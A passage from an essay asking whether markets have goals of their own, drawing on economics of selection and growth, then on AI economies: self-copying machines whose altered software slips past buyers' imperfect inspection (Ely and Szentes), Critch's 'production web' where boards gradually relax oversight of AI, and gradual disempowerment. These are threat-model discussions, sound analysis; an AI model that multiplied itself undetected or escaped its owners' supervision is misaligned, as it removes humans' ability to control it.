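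If the market aims only at the surplus of the people who trade in it, the test can't distinguish the market's goal from the traders' goals. The market would pass, because any change in that surplus changes some trader's gains, and the trader responds. But the result would be the same if the traders were the only agents there.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns an idea like Dennett's into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Roughly, we suppose that a system pursues a certain utility function with some degree of carelessness, and choose the degree that best predicts its behaviour. The score is how much better this predicts the behaviour than assuming that all available actions are equally likely.

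The egg market can trade between zero and four trays, and the largest possible surplus for each number is £0, £7, £10, £9 and £4 respectively. A blind guess gives each number a probability of 1/5. If the market sells two trays every Saturday, the hypothesis that it always maximises surplus predicts this with certainty, and the score is log 5, or about 1.61. If it sells two trays on eight Saturdays out of ten and three on the others, the score is about 1.10. If each number is equally likely, the score is zero.

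But a made-up function like the one for the traffic jam, which equals 1 when the market sells two trays and 0 otherwise, also scores 1.61 in the first case. MacDermott and colleagues deal with this problem by letting us define the utility function over variables that exclude the system's own actions. Watching the system in different circumstances also helps. When a fifth farmer with a cost of £3 joins, the market sells three trays, as a surplus maximiser would, whereas a system maximising the made-up function would still sell two.

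So total surplus can score well on genuine evidence. But the score measures how well a description predicts, and farmers and households who each look after themselves would produce the same sales. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to the internal states of neural networks, which would let it draw on more than behaviour. Inside the egg market, eight people each track one price and one limit, and none of them tracks the surplus.

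The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) suggests that a goal exists only relative to an observer. That is about right for the quiet Saturdays, when several descriptions fit equally well and we can choose the most convenient. We have less choice in the case of the polluted stream, because anyone who predicts that the market will switch to the £6 farmer will be wrong, whatever stance they take.

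### Getting round a price cap

The strongest everyday reason for treating markets as agents is that they seem to resist suppression. *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the idea seriously for this reason. When a government suppresses a market, the market adapts, and outcomes the government thought it had eliminated reappear in new forms, which we describe by saying that prices found another way.

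Suppose the council caps the price of a tray at £3, so that only the £2 farmer can sell at a profit, and the £9 household buys her eggs. The £7 household and the £4 farmer could still gain £3 between them by trading a second tray, so the household might pay £3 for the eggs and another £2.50 for the basket. An observer who thought of the market as an agent determined to sell two trays would have predicted something like this without knowing anything about the people involved.

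A model of the traders predicts this too, and also predicts when it will stop. If the household and the farmer expect fines of more than £3 in total, selling the basket isn't worth the risk, and only one tray will change hands. The observer would have to add that the market's determination to sell a second tray is worth exactly £3, and could only find that out in advance by looking at the household and the farmer.

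In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) raises a similar doubt about companies and committees. He argues that List and Pettit overlook how members of a group act strategically towards each other, and that taking this into account lets us explain the group's behaviour through individuals. For example, a committee member may misreport her opinion to get the decision she wants, and someone who knew only the committee's official beliefs would not predict this. On his view, group agency can be a useful fiction, but the real agents are individuals.

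If Moen is right that committees are not agents, then markets, which don't even have an official opinion, are not agents either. But we can reject the case for markets without accepting Moen's claim about committees. In the cases considered here, once we know the traders and the rules, treating the market as an agent adds no correct predictions and sometimes adds false ones. It is still often convenient to talk about the market as a whole, and a trader with no information about other traders may have no alternative.

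### Bees and egg farmers

Defenders of market agency can reply that this standard is too high, because it would also disqualify beehives. A biologist who knew what every bee would do in every situation could predict the hive without treating it as an agent. Yet Pettit, who sets demanding conditions for agency in human groups, accepts that hives are agents. An auction for a single good behaves much like a hive. It recovers when a seller disappears or demand changes, and it would lose little surplus if we replaced its traders. Its prices respond to facts scattered among its members, and in a prediction market of Kelly bettors, prices update by Bayes' theorem. If a hive has goals, it seems arbitrary to deny them to an auction.

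The difference between a hive and a market appears when the members' interests conflict with the supposed goal of the whole. A worker bee that stings a mammal usually dies, but her sting makes the hive safer. Natural selection has shaped her behaviour around the colony's survival, so we need the colony's goal to explain why she stings. Nothing comparable shapes the egg farmers' behaviour. When the stream became polluted, the £4 farmer's interest conflicted with total surplus, which we might have taken for the market's goal, and the outcome followed the farmer's interest. The mineral water owners likewise restricted output when they could gain by it, though this reduced total surplus from £64 to £54.

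An auction for a single good can correct itself and carry information when the traders are people who learn, but the goals that explain its corrections belong to the traders. When traders bid at random, the surplus stays high even though the auction doesn't correct itself. A market of Kelly bettors produces excellent estimates but has no goal that they serve. In Scarf's economy, the market fails to correct itself even though every price responds correctly to shortages.

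The wholesale electricity markets whose software searches for the schedule with the largest total surplus come much closer to meeting Pettit's conditions. The software represents the situation using bids and the state of the power stations. If a station fails, the operator runs the search again without it, and other stations take over its output. The search would go on as before even if all the generators changed owners. Here a part of the market does act to bring about a large surplus, a goal given to it by engineers and regulators, even when a particular generator would prefer something else.

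## Growth and accumulation as products of competition

In most of the markets described so far, the traders were already in place. Over decades, competition also changes who the traders are. Those who keep losing money leave, like the egg farmers who gave up their hens, and firms that make money can expand. Some economists have compared this to natural selection. The comparison suggests that markets favour profit or growth whatever the people in them want. That would be the closest thing so far to an end that belongs to the market rather than to its members.

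### Travellers from Chicago

The economist Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling once the tanks run dry, even though the travellers don't know. If the stations were moved to another road, the pattern of traffic would change even if no traveller changed course.

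Alchian thought that firms survive in much the same way. A firm stays in business if it makes a profit, whether through careful planning, habit or luck. He imagined firms acting at random to show that an economist can predict which kinds of firm will last without assuming that any of them knows what it is doing. He did not think real firms act at random. They also copy successful firms, and sometimes improve on them by accident when the copy is inexact.

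In this argument, a business must make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit. Alchian compares competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. If all the farmers in the egg market waste feed, the ones who waste least will stay in business.

Milton Friedman drew a bolder conclusion in 1953, that firms behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and were maximising their expected returns. Businessmen may decide by habit or chance, he argued, but those whose decisions fall well short of the maximum will lose resources and need outside money to keep going. He compared this to the leaves on a tree, which are denser where there is more sun, as if each leaf had looked for the best position. Friedman was defending an assumption that economists use for prediction, and did not claim that markets want profit. But his conclusion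 holds only if some firms actually maximise profit and drive out the rest, which Alchian's argument does not establish.

### When the best-run firms lose

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) examines this inference in a mathematical model. Firms in the model cannot borrow. Each has one owner, who decides after every round of sales how much of the revenue to spend on herself and how much to reinvest in inputs for the next round. Some firms produce in the most profitable way open to them, and others follow a less profitable rule.

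Friedman's conclusion holds if the owners are equally patient, meaning that they give the same weight to future consumption relative to present consumption. If a firm keeps earning clearly less than a profit-maximising rival, its share of all capital shrinks towards zero, even if the two firms are in different industries. The exception is a firm that is the only producer of some good, because the good's price would rise without limit as the firm's output fell.

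Differences in patience can reverse the result. Suppose Jane's firm is as profitable as it could be and turns every £1 of inputs into £1.12 of revenue. She reinvests 90 per cent of the revenue, so her capital is multiplied by 0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008 in each round. Tom runs his firm badly and gets only £1.08, but he reinvests 95 per cent, so his capital is multiplied by 1.026. If this continues, Tom will end up with nearly all the capital. Jane preferred to spend more early on, so she hasn't made a mistake.

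Even if every firm maximises profit and every owner is equally patient, the economy may never become efficient. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two firms make goods that people use together, such as cups and saucers. From a unit of clay, one firm makes a cup and a tenth of a saucer, while the other makes a saucer and almost no cups. When the cup maker has too much capital, it makes too many cups and their price falls sharply. It then loses money and can buy less clay, so cups become scarce and expensive, and the firm grows too large again. With a fairly strong link between the goods (r = −2 in their notation), efficiency would require the cup maker to use about 54 per cent of the clay in every round. Under their formulas, its share instead alternates between about 79 and 36 per cent.

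In another of their examples, two of four firms, working in the right proportions, could make more of both goods from the same inputs than the other two. Yet if people want the goods in nearly fixed proportions, only the two inefficient firms survive. A newcomer to that economy with one of the better methods loses its money even if it starts with a third of the capital. The efficient pair could survive by merging, since a single owner would divide the inputs between them in the right proportions.

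Outside investors can't be relied on to solve the problem by moving money to the right firms in time. If they all had correct expectations and could trade contracts for every contingency, they would never fund badly run firms, and there would be nothing left for selection to do. But some investors are wrong, and such contracts often don't exist. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007), a survey of this research, describes how over-optimistic investors can then push up the price of an asset until better-informed people prefer to spend more now and save less. That choice is sensible, but it reduces their share of the wealth, and firms that the optimists like can stay in business.

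### Owners who reinvest more

Saving affects who owns the capital even when all firms are equally well run. Suppose two groups of firms each start with £100 million of capital and earn 10 per cent a year. Owners in one group reinvest 90 per cent of their earnings, so their capital grows by 9 per cent a year. Owners in the other group reinvest 60 per cent, so their capital grows by 6 per cent.

| Year | Thrifty group (£m) | Other group (£m) | Thrifty group's share | Growth of all capital |
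|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 25 | 862 | 429 | 67% | 8.0% |
| 50 | 7,436 | 1,842 | 80% | 8.4% |

After 50 years the thrifty group holds about 80 per cent of the capital, and the economy accumulates capital faster than at the start. No owner has changed their habits, and nobody aimed for faster accumulation.

The other group is not clearly worse off as a result. In the first year its owners spend £4 million, while the thrifty owners spend £1 million. The thrifty owners' spending catches up only after about 50 years, when each group spends about £74 million a year and many of the original savers would be dead.

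Blume and Easley's survey reports a more general version of this result, which they proved in 1992. In a market for risky assets, an investor who saves at the highest rate and divides her savings among the assets according to the true probabilities eventually owns everything if nobody else invests in the same way. Her strategy extends the Kelly rule from the prediction market to include a decision about how much to save.

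Such an investor has the fastest growth, but not necessarily the highest expected profit. A venture that is equally likely to gain 80 per cent or lose 60 per cent each year gains 10 per cent a year on average. But an owner who keeps all her money in it will turn £100 into £72 over one good year and one bad one, and she would do better with a safe 4 per cent. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) similarly proves that an entrepreneur who maximises the expected total of her dividends, counting later ones for less, is certain to fail eventually. As Blume and Easley explain, her policy limits how much money she leaves in the firm. If her reserves can cover only four bad years in a row and one year in four is bad on average, she will eventually face five in a row and be ruined.

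### Marx on capital

Karl Marx thought that accumulation was part of the nature of capital. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he contrasts two kinds of exchange. A weaver sells his linen to buy a Bible, and the exchange has served its purpose once he has the Bible. A capitalist buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. He started with money and ends with more of it, so he has as much reason to repeat the exchange as he had to begin. Marx describes capital as self-expanding value that changes from money into goods and then into more money, and he writes as if value itself were acting. In his theory, the extra £10 ultimately comes from workers, whose labour adds more value than their wages cost. Most economists today reject that account of profit, but his argument about competition does not depend on it.

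Taken literally, this gives capital a goal, but Marx also explains how people come to act on it. He calls the capitalist "capital personified" and says that competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on each capitalist from outside. Suppose a mill owner is content to live on his profits. If a new loom reduces the cost of a length of cloth from £10 to £8, and his rivals lower their price to £8.50, he will lose £1.50 on every length he sells until he buys the new looms or closes.

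He is under much more pressure than the less thrifty owners in the reinvestment example, whose firms kept growing at 6 per cent and only shrank as a share of the total. But he only has to match his rivals' costs, which may require new machines but not a bigger mill, unless size itself makes cloth cheaper. Competition from his rivals is enough to explain why he invests. Saying that capital also wanted to expand would not help us predict which looms he buys, or when.

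### Must the whole economy grow?

Pressure on each firm to grow does not mean that the whole economy needs to grow. In Blume and Easley's model, firms expand, shrink and disappear, but the economy cannot grow indefinitely. Its output is limited because workers bring the same quantity of inputs to market in every round.

Such an economy could stay in balance. Suppose that firms sell £100 million worth of goods a year after replacing their worn-out machines, and pay £80 million to workers and £20 million to owners. If everyone spends what they receive, the firms sell £100 million worth again the next year. They make a profit every year without growing. If the owners instead spend £15 million and save the rest, the firms can't sell £5 million worth of goods unless someone borrows the money and spends or invests it. So the economy needs an outlet for the owners' savings because the owners insist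 on accumulating.

Mathias Binswanger argued in 2009 that the banking system creates a need for growth regardless of what owners want. Firms pay for production with bank loans and owe interest on them. Much of that interest returns to firms when bank staff and shareholders spend their income on goods, but banks keep part of it to build their own capital. Firms as a group then make losses unless new loans replace the money banks keep, so lending has to keep growing, and the economy has to grow with it.

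Siemoneit, in *Growth imperatives as a conflict between efficiency and justice* (2023), rejects this argument because he finds the accounting in such models inconsistent and sees no theoretical support for an assumption their conclusion depends on. The argument does have one weak point. A bank needs more capital of its own when it lends more, but if its lending stays the same, it could pay out all its profit, and the money would return to firms.

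The wider debate often conflates different claims. *Growth imperatives* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2019) sorts them by how much coercion they involve and by whether they concern firms, households or states. Siemoneit concludes that technology forces firms to keep investing, as it forced the mill owner, and that it affects households in a similar way. A car, for example, is a convenience when few people have one, but once shops and employers assume that everybody drives, a household without a car loses time and money.

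Siemoneit thinks states have to promote growth because they fear unemployment. If output per hour rises by 2 per cent a year and total output stays the same, the economy needs 18 per cent fewer hours of work after ten years. This is a serious political problem, but a country could also solve it by cutting the working week from 40 hours to about 33, with the same output and weekly pay. Firms might not do this by themselves, because each worker costs money to hire and train, so it may be cheaper to dismiss some and keep the others on full hours. A government would probably have to require shorter hours or pay firms to offer them.

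In theory, then, a market economy can be stable without growth. Robert Solow, who developed the standard model of economic growth, also denied that capitalism has to grow. In practice, as the reinvestment example shows, this is difficult because a stable economy without growth needs owners who spend their profits, while competition gradually moves capital to those who reinvest them. This process would slow as returns fell, because owners would have less profit to reinvest. Until then, it would keep adding to the savings that have to be put to use.

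### Hayek on population

Late in life, Hayek used selection to explain the growth of populations, a much larger outcome than any firm's profits. *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) argues that rules such as private property, contract and saving spread because the groups that followed them could feed more people. In Hayek's account, these groups grew and displaced or absorbed others. Poor people also moved to the edges of growing cities, where they found work and gradually adopted the local rules. He wrote that the "numbers kept alive by differing systems of rules decide which system will dominate".

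Hayek did not think anyone had intended this, nor did he claim that a larger population is good in some absolute sense. When he calls producing more human beings the main "purpose" to which our bodies and traditions are adapted, he puts the word in quotation marks. He also accepted that population growth could lower average income. If ten people earn £100 each, and the market makes it possible for ten more people to live, earning £40 each, the average falls to £70 although nobody has become poorer.

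He concluded that most people now alive depend on markets for their food, so abandoning markets would kill a great many of them. If that is true, it is a strong reason to keep markets, but it would be equally strong if someone had deliberately designed them, so it doesn't depend on how market rules spread.

In *The Evolution of the Market*, Sugden agrees with Hayek that nobody designed markets, but he doubts both Hayek's history and the conclusions he hopes to draw from it. A faster-growing group does not always displace its neighbours. Armies depend on command more than on trade, so a badly run planned economy may win a war. And if the growing group sends workers to its neighbour, their cheap labour may help the neighbour's population to grow too.

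Sugden prefers to explain how rules survive rather than how groups survive. A rule can spread if each person does better by following it, whatever its effect on the group. He imagines a self-sufficient people who begin to sell fish to outsiders and eventually fish the species to extinction. Suppose there are 100 villagers, and selling fish earns each of them £10 a week, but every villager who does it reduces the value of everybody's catch by 20p a week. Each villager gains £9.80 by joining in, so they all do. Each then earns an extra £10 a week but loses £20, and so ends up £10 a week worse off than if nobody had sold fish.

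Hayek could reply that such a village will eventually shrink, and its rules will decline with it. But that may take generations, and the practice may have spread to other villages by then. Sugden compares the practice to deadly viruses, which replicate very successfully in human populations. Anything that gets copied, including a machine that copies itself, can become common without being good for anyone. Sugden says that if we must attribute a purpose to something that evolved, the purpose is replication.

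### Does selection amount to a goal?

Selection can give a habit a function. Reinvesting increases an owner's capital, which is partly why so much capital belongs to people who reinvest. But a system has a goal only if it acts when the outcome fails. Suppose all the owners in the example begin to reinvest only 60 per cent. Growth falls to 6 per cent, and nothing in the market pushes it back up. Growth would slowly recover if someone who reinvested 90 per cent happened to arrive, but if she started with 1 per cent of the capital, she would need about 165 years to own half of it. Competition could not produce such an owner if nobody already had her habits.

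It is also hard to say what a market's goal would be. Profit doesn't fit, because Tom's badly run firm beat Jane's, and efficiency doesn't fit, because the two best firms can disappear. Growth fits every case, but only as a matter of arithmetic, since the owners whose capital grows fastest come to own most of it. To learn more than that, we have to find out which habits make capital grow, and Blume and Easley's examples show that the answer depends on prices and on who else is in the market.

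When an economy does accumulate faster, we can't tell from total figures whether selection was responsible or people simply wanted more. Alchian's discussion of wages suggests that we can find out by following individual firms. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman says in a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. The average firm may still come to use fewer workers for each machine, because firms that relied heavily on labour had higher costs and closed. In the reinvestment example, the average share of earnings reinvested rises from 75 to 84 per cent entirely because the group that reinvests more comes to hold a larger share of the capital. If both groups had kept equal capital and raised their own rates by nine points, the average would have risen by the same amount, but because owners changed what they did.

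They might have changed out of fear, like the mill owner, and not because they wanted more. Looking at an owner who is temporarily safe from rivals, such as a patent holder, would help distinguish the two motives. If she reinvests as much as before, she probably wants to grow. If she cuts back when she gets the patent and starts investing again shortly before it expires, competition was driving her.

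A firm's long survival is poor evidence either way, because some very old firms may have lasted by chance. Alchian cites a calculation by the French mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

Selection and the desire to accumulate can also work together. In Blume and Easley's model, owners save because they care about the future, and competition then leaves the capital with the most patient of them. Someone who interviewed only the surviving owners would miss people like Jane, who spent her money years ago. They would find that nearly all the owners were keen to accumulate, and might conclude that people in general are like that.

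## Whether an economy of machines could stop producing for people

The owners in the reinvestment example saved most of their earnings but spent the rest on themselves. If machines did the buying as well as the work, an economy might keep accumulating without making anything for people. Scott Alexander imagined such an economy in his blog post *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016).

He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its product helps a mother drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If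 this happened everywhere, the economy could keep building mines, roads and factories even though none of them were for people.

Alexander also gives a simpler example with two companies. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. By trading with each other, they could end up filling the universe with steel and robots that nobody wants, though neither company aims at that outcome.

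Alexander himself doubted that such a loop would form except by accident. He reasoned that the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every company serves people directly or indirectly. He also thought people would remain the ultimate shareholders. But the chain between a company and the people it serves could be very long. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the consumer, and each passes on 99 per cent of the benefit it receives, only about 37 per cent of the benefit of the mine's work reaches the consumer.

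### Who sells the ore?

The economist Robert Murphy replied a few weeks later in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), published by the Foundation for Economic Education. He first objected that the loop would earn no return. If a robot and a quantity of steel keep turning into each other, steel delivered in thirty years must be worth as much as steel today, which would be a strange coincidence when interest rates are usually positive. Murphy calls this objection a quibble, and it is easy to answer. If it takes 10 tonnes of steel to build a robot, and the robot digs up enough ore to make 11 tonnes of steel before it wears out, the number of robots grows by 10 per cent each cycle.

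Murphy's main objection is that making the extra steel takes iron ore, which somebody owns. If people own it, the robots can't multiply without their consent.

The owner will also want something in return. She might accept a robot to dig her garden, but then the loop has produced something for a person. If she wants money, the companies must get it by selling steel or robots to somebody outside the loop. So a loop that pays people for its ore cannot be completely closed.

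Murphy then makes a more general argument from the theory of value that Menger introduced in 1871. Land for growing grapes is expensive because people will pay a lot for wine. Likewise, the price of every input depends on what final customers will pay for the product, so each company must eventually satisfy those customers or go out of business.

However, this theory does not require the final customer to be a person. Murphy prefers the word "customer" to "consumer" because charities and religious bodies also buy things. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support research in mathematics. The charity has the goal its founder gave it, and Alexander expects its influence to match its share of the money, say 0.1 per cent. But that share can grow if the charity reinvests more of its earnings than other owners do, like the thrifty owners in the reinvestment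 example.

A commenter on Murphy's blog post *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) asked why efficient robots couldn't buy up the land and raw materials. Murphy answered that robots are property, so an owner would first have to deliberately release them from his control. Murphy thought this possibility gave humanity little reason to worry.

But one owner's choice can affect everyone else. Murphy's argument shows that owners can refuse to sell, though they may not want to. If the freed robots offer good prices, landowners may sell to them one by one, and each may be glad to have the money. Their grandchildren will then have no land, and no money from the sale either if the sellers spent it.

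### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) examine a similar danger in a model where people never sell their property. Consumers own all the firms and all the electricity. Firms use machines and electricity to make new machines or consumer goods. The supply of electricity is fixed, and the machines wear out after each round of production.

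If H is the number of machines and E the amount of electricity, total output is F(H, E). Doubling both inputs doubles output, but adding machines without more electricity raises output by less and less. The economy has to replace its machines, so people can consume at most F(H, E) − H. Ely and Szentes leave the function general, but one example is F = 4HE/(H + E). With 100 units of electricity, the economy can sustain the following.

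| Machines | Total output | Output needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. This is also the equilibrium in an ordinary competitive market, as we would expect from the first welfare theorem. Suppose a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of consumer goods each cost £1. A firm spends £2 on a machine and a unit of electricity, produces another machine and a unit of goods, and sells them for £2. The owners of the electricity receive £100 and buy all 100 units of goods.

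Ely and Szentes then let software decide how to divide the output. Each machine runs an AI with a parameter h. The AI first makes h new machines, then uses the remaining output for consumer goods. It copies its own software onto every machine it makes. People still decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it.

The efficient value is h = 1, because each machine then replaces itself and makes goods with the rest. But copying errors can alter a machine's software. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium *evolutionarily stable* if a few machines with altered software, which they compare to biological mutants, do not multiply faster than the others.

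Suppose a machine appears with h = 1.5. If buyers can read its software perfectly, they may value machines of this type at nothing. A firm that ran it would spend £1 on electricity and get 50p worth of goods and some worthless machines, so the firm would do better to unplug the machine. The efficient equilibrium is then stable.

Transparency makes it possible to keep the altered machines out, but does not guarantee it. If buyers could identify these machines and still paid £1 for them, the firm would break even and keep its machine running, and the number of altered machines would grow by half every round. Ely and Szentes prove only that some equilibrium prices keep such machines out.

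If buyers know nothing about the software, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity, so the altered machines replace the others. The only stable equilibrium is in the last row of the table, where 300 machines each get a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to make one copy. No altered machine can make more copies than that. A machine that set aside some output for people would make fewer, so its kind would die out.

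### Almost perfect transparency

Ely and Szentes prove that, under their assumptions, the result does not gradually improve as buyers learn more. If buyers' information is even slightly imperfect, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which people consume nothing.

In the model, buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine has made. Suppose the reading can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1. A normal machine makes one copy, so its reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1. In equilibrium, buyers expect only normal machines, so they treat all machines with readings in this range alike.

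Ely and Szentes then assume the worst for the altered machines, which is that buyers scrap all the copies made by any machine with a reading above 1.1. On average, a machine with parameter h will still leave at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

copies, where a is the largest possible error and G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. In this example, the results are as follows.

| Extra copies per round | Chance that buyers scrap the copies | Surviving copies per machine |
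|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

Buyers eliminate the machines that deviate most, but small deviations persist. Halving a machine's deviation halves its advantage but cuts its risk of elimination to a quarter, because only the largest errors, which are rare, can then push its reading above 1.1. Better instruments only reduce the size of the deviation that succeeds. If the largest error were 0.01, a machine that made 0.01 per cent more copies than normal would still multiply.

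The theorem doesn't specify how fast this happens. With errors of up to 0.1 and the harshest treatment by buyers, machines making 1 per cent extra copies would need nearly 1,900 rounds to grow from one in a million to one in a hundred. With errors a tenth as large, the fastest-growing type would need about 184,000 rounds. People would have plenty of time to notice that something was wrong.

The parameter h is a rule for dividing output, and the rules that leave the most copies become common. This selection eliminates all consumption, even though nothing in the model has the goal of replacing consumer goods with machines. Sugden's villagers ended up without fish in much the same way.

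### What the owners still own

This model seems designed to answer Murphy, since consumers own the electricity and the firms. In the equilibrium where only machines are made, nobody has stolen anything from consumers. Electricity and machines have a price of zero, so firms have no costs or revenue. They break even and therefore pass Murphy's test of profit and loss. Menger's theory holds too, because inputs that make nothing people want are worth nothing.

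Murphy could reply that nobody would go on giving electricity away. In the model, owners supply all their electricity at any price because they have no other use for it. If they could light their homes with it instead, they would stop supplying the firms once the price fell low enough, and the machines would shut down. So Murphy is right that robots can't multiply forever without the owners' consent.

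But turning off the machines would not bring back consumer goods. The machines in this equilibrium have h = 4, and no machine can produce 4 units, so none makes anything for people, however much electricity it receives. The owners would need machines with the old software, which they no longer have and cannot write.

This last assumption matters a great deal, because a firm that had kept a machine with the original software could make a fortune selling goods to people who had none. Ely and Szentes assume that people cannot modify the software, and that each machine copies only itself. Today a company can install software from a master copy and check that every installed version is identical to it. This check would catch accidental copying errors even if the company didn't understand how its AI worked. Unwanted changes are harder to catch when an AI designs its successor, because the new software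 is supposed to be different, so there is no original to compare it with.

The result also depends on how likely errors of different sizes are in the readings. Ely and Szentes assume that the likelihood of an error changes continuously with its size, so the largest errors are extremely rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1 per cent extra copies would be caught 5 per cent of the time. If buyers scrapped every machine they caught, the descendants of such a machine would dwindle, and the efficient equilibrium could survive.

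Even with the original kind of error, owners could stop the altered machines by agreeing to scrap the copies made by any machine with a reading above 1.08 instead of 1.1. They would lose about 2 per cent of the copies made by normal machines but 4.5 per cent of those made by machines with a 1 per cent advantage, so the altered machines would fall behind. No firm would do this alone, because each firm believes that all machines in the normal range are sound and would buy the copies marked for scrap at a discount.

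The model is therefore a good reason to think that prices alone may fail to control software that copies itself. It is a much weaker basis for predicting what happens when owners keep backups, compare records over many rounds, or agree on rules.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch was more concerned about pressure on owners to give up control. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes a "production web", which begins with software that advises managers. Companies that let the software make decisions become faster than their rivals, so the rivals adopt it too. Automated companies in mining, construction and other industries begin to trade mostly with one another, and after a few years they need nothing from companies outside the group.

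The companies keep selling people cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they have done any harm. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Once the companies no longer need people's cooperation, they use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

Critch tells the story several times, changing who does what. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same. He uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for a process that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead along the way, and someone who stops to look in a window will catch up with the others.

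Critch also describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps production getting faster. This sounds like a goal, but he declines to treat the process as an agent because he thinks that would cause more confusion than it is worth. Unlike the walkers, who all want to get to the restaurant, the boards may all wish that everybody would slow down. If they agreed to slow down, each board could still gain by secretly speeding up, just as each owner of a mineral spring could gain by breaking an agreement to restrict output. The boards would then restore the pace by pursuing their own goals.

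Other AI safety researchers questioned whether competition could cause the disaster by itself. A company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted might invest as heavily as its rivals, but it would eventually use the proceeds as the shareholders wished, and they would presumably want to stay alive. The critics concluded that the companies in Critch's story must have escaped their shareholders' control, and they thought the obvious remedy was to build AI that reliably does what its owners want.

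Critch replied that control is a matter of degree. A board might review its AI's decisions every week at first, then less often after finding that the reviews slow the company down. The AI might even warn the board that with fewer reviews it will serve the board less well. The board accepts this because other boards are doing the same, and none of them manages to negotiate a general slowdown.

How plausible this is depends partly on how much a company loses by looking after people. Suppose all capital earns 10 per cent a year. Most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their earnings, while a few reinvest 95 per cent and spend the rest on human needs. After about 98 years, the first group's capital has grown 10,000-fold and the second group's about 7,000-fold. The second group has less than it would have had, but it still has an enormous amount to spend. One critic added that a few powerful governments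 could force companies to slow down if their own AI advisers warned them that everyone was about to die.

I find nothing in competition itself that would take the proceeds away from the shareholders. But Critch's argument is strongest on supervision, which could cost much more than feeding people, because a company that waits for human approval may lose every deal to one that doesn't.

### When the economy no longer needs workers

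Most people own little land and few shares, and live mainly by selling their labour. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this is why the economy serves them as well as it does. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. People can influence companies deliberately, through strikes and boycotts, but most of their influence comes from being paid for their work and spending the money.

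If AI did the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence would weaken. This is a more serious problem for Murphy than the steel loop, because it can arise even when everyone respects property rights. An owner of iron ore can refuse to sell to a company that needs it, but a worker has no such power over a company that doesn't need her labour.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain well off but control a shrinking part of the economy. If output grew from £100 billion to £2,000 billion while the share spent by consumers fell from 70 to 7 per cent, their consumption would double from £70 billion to £140 billion. The other £1,860 billion would go elsewhere, perhaps into computing centres that do calculations for other machines.

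In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI companies might outbid farmers for land and energy. If a field that earns a farmer £200 a year would earn £2,000 as the site of a computing centre, its owner will probably rent it to the centre, and food will become more expensive. A landowner can easily afford the higher price, but someone who has lost her wages and owns no land may not. People as a group lose out completely only if AI systems come to own the land, or if people have so little claim on its owners that the rent does not reach them.

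Governments could tax the owners and give everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have historically needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to listen to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies could use their wealth to influence its policies.

This argument is mostly about outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues call a social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, so an economy can become misaligned without having any objective of its own. In their more extreme scenarios, resources go towards goals that mean nothing to people. These could be the goals of particular AI systems, but the argument about wages does not depend on them.

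Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this account hardly fight back. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and treat technology as though it developed by itself while society adjusted. History has many examples of people resisting or redirecting new technology. The expectation of powerful AI could also provoke a major conflict before the technology arrives, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank.

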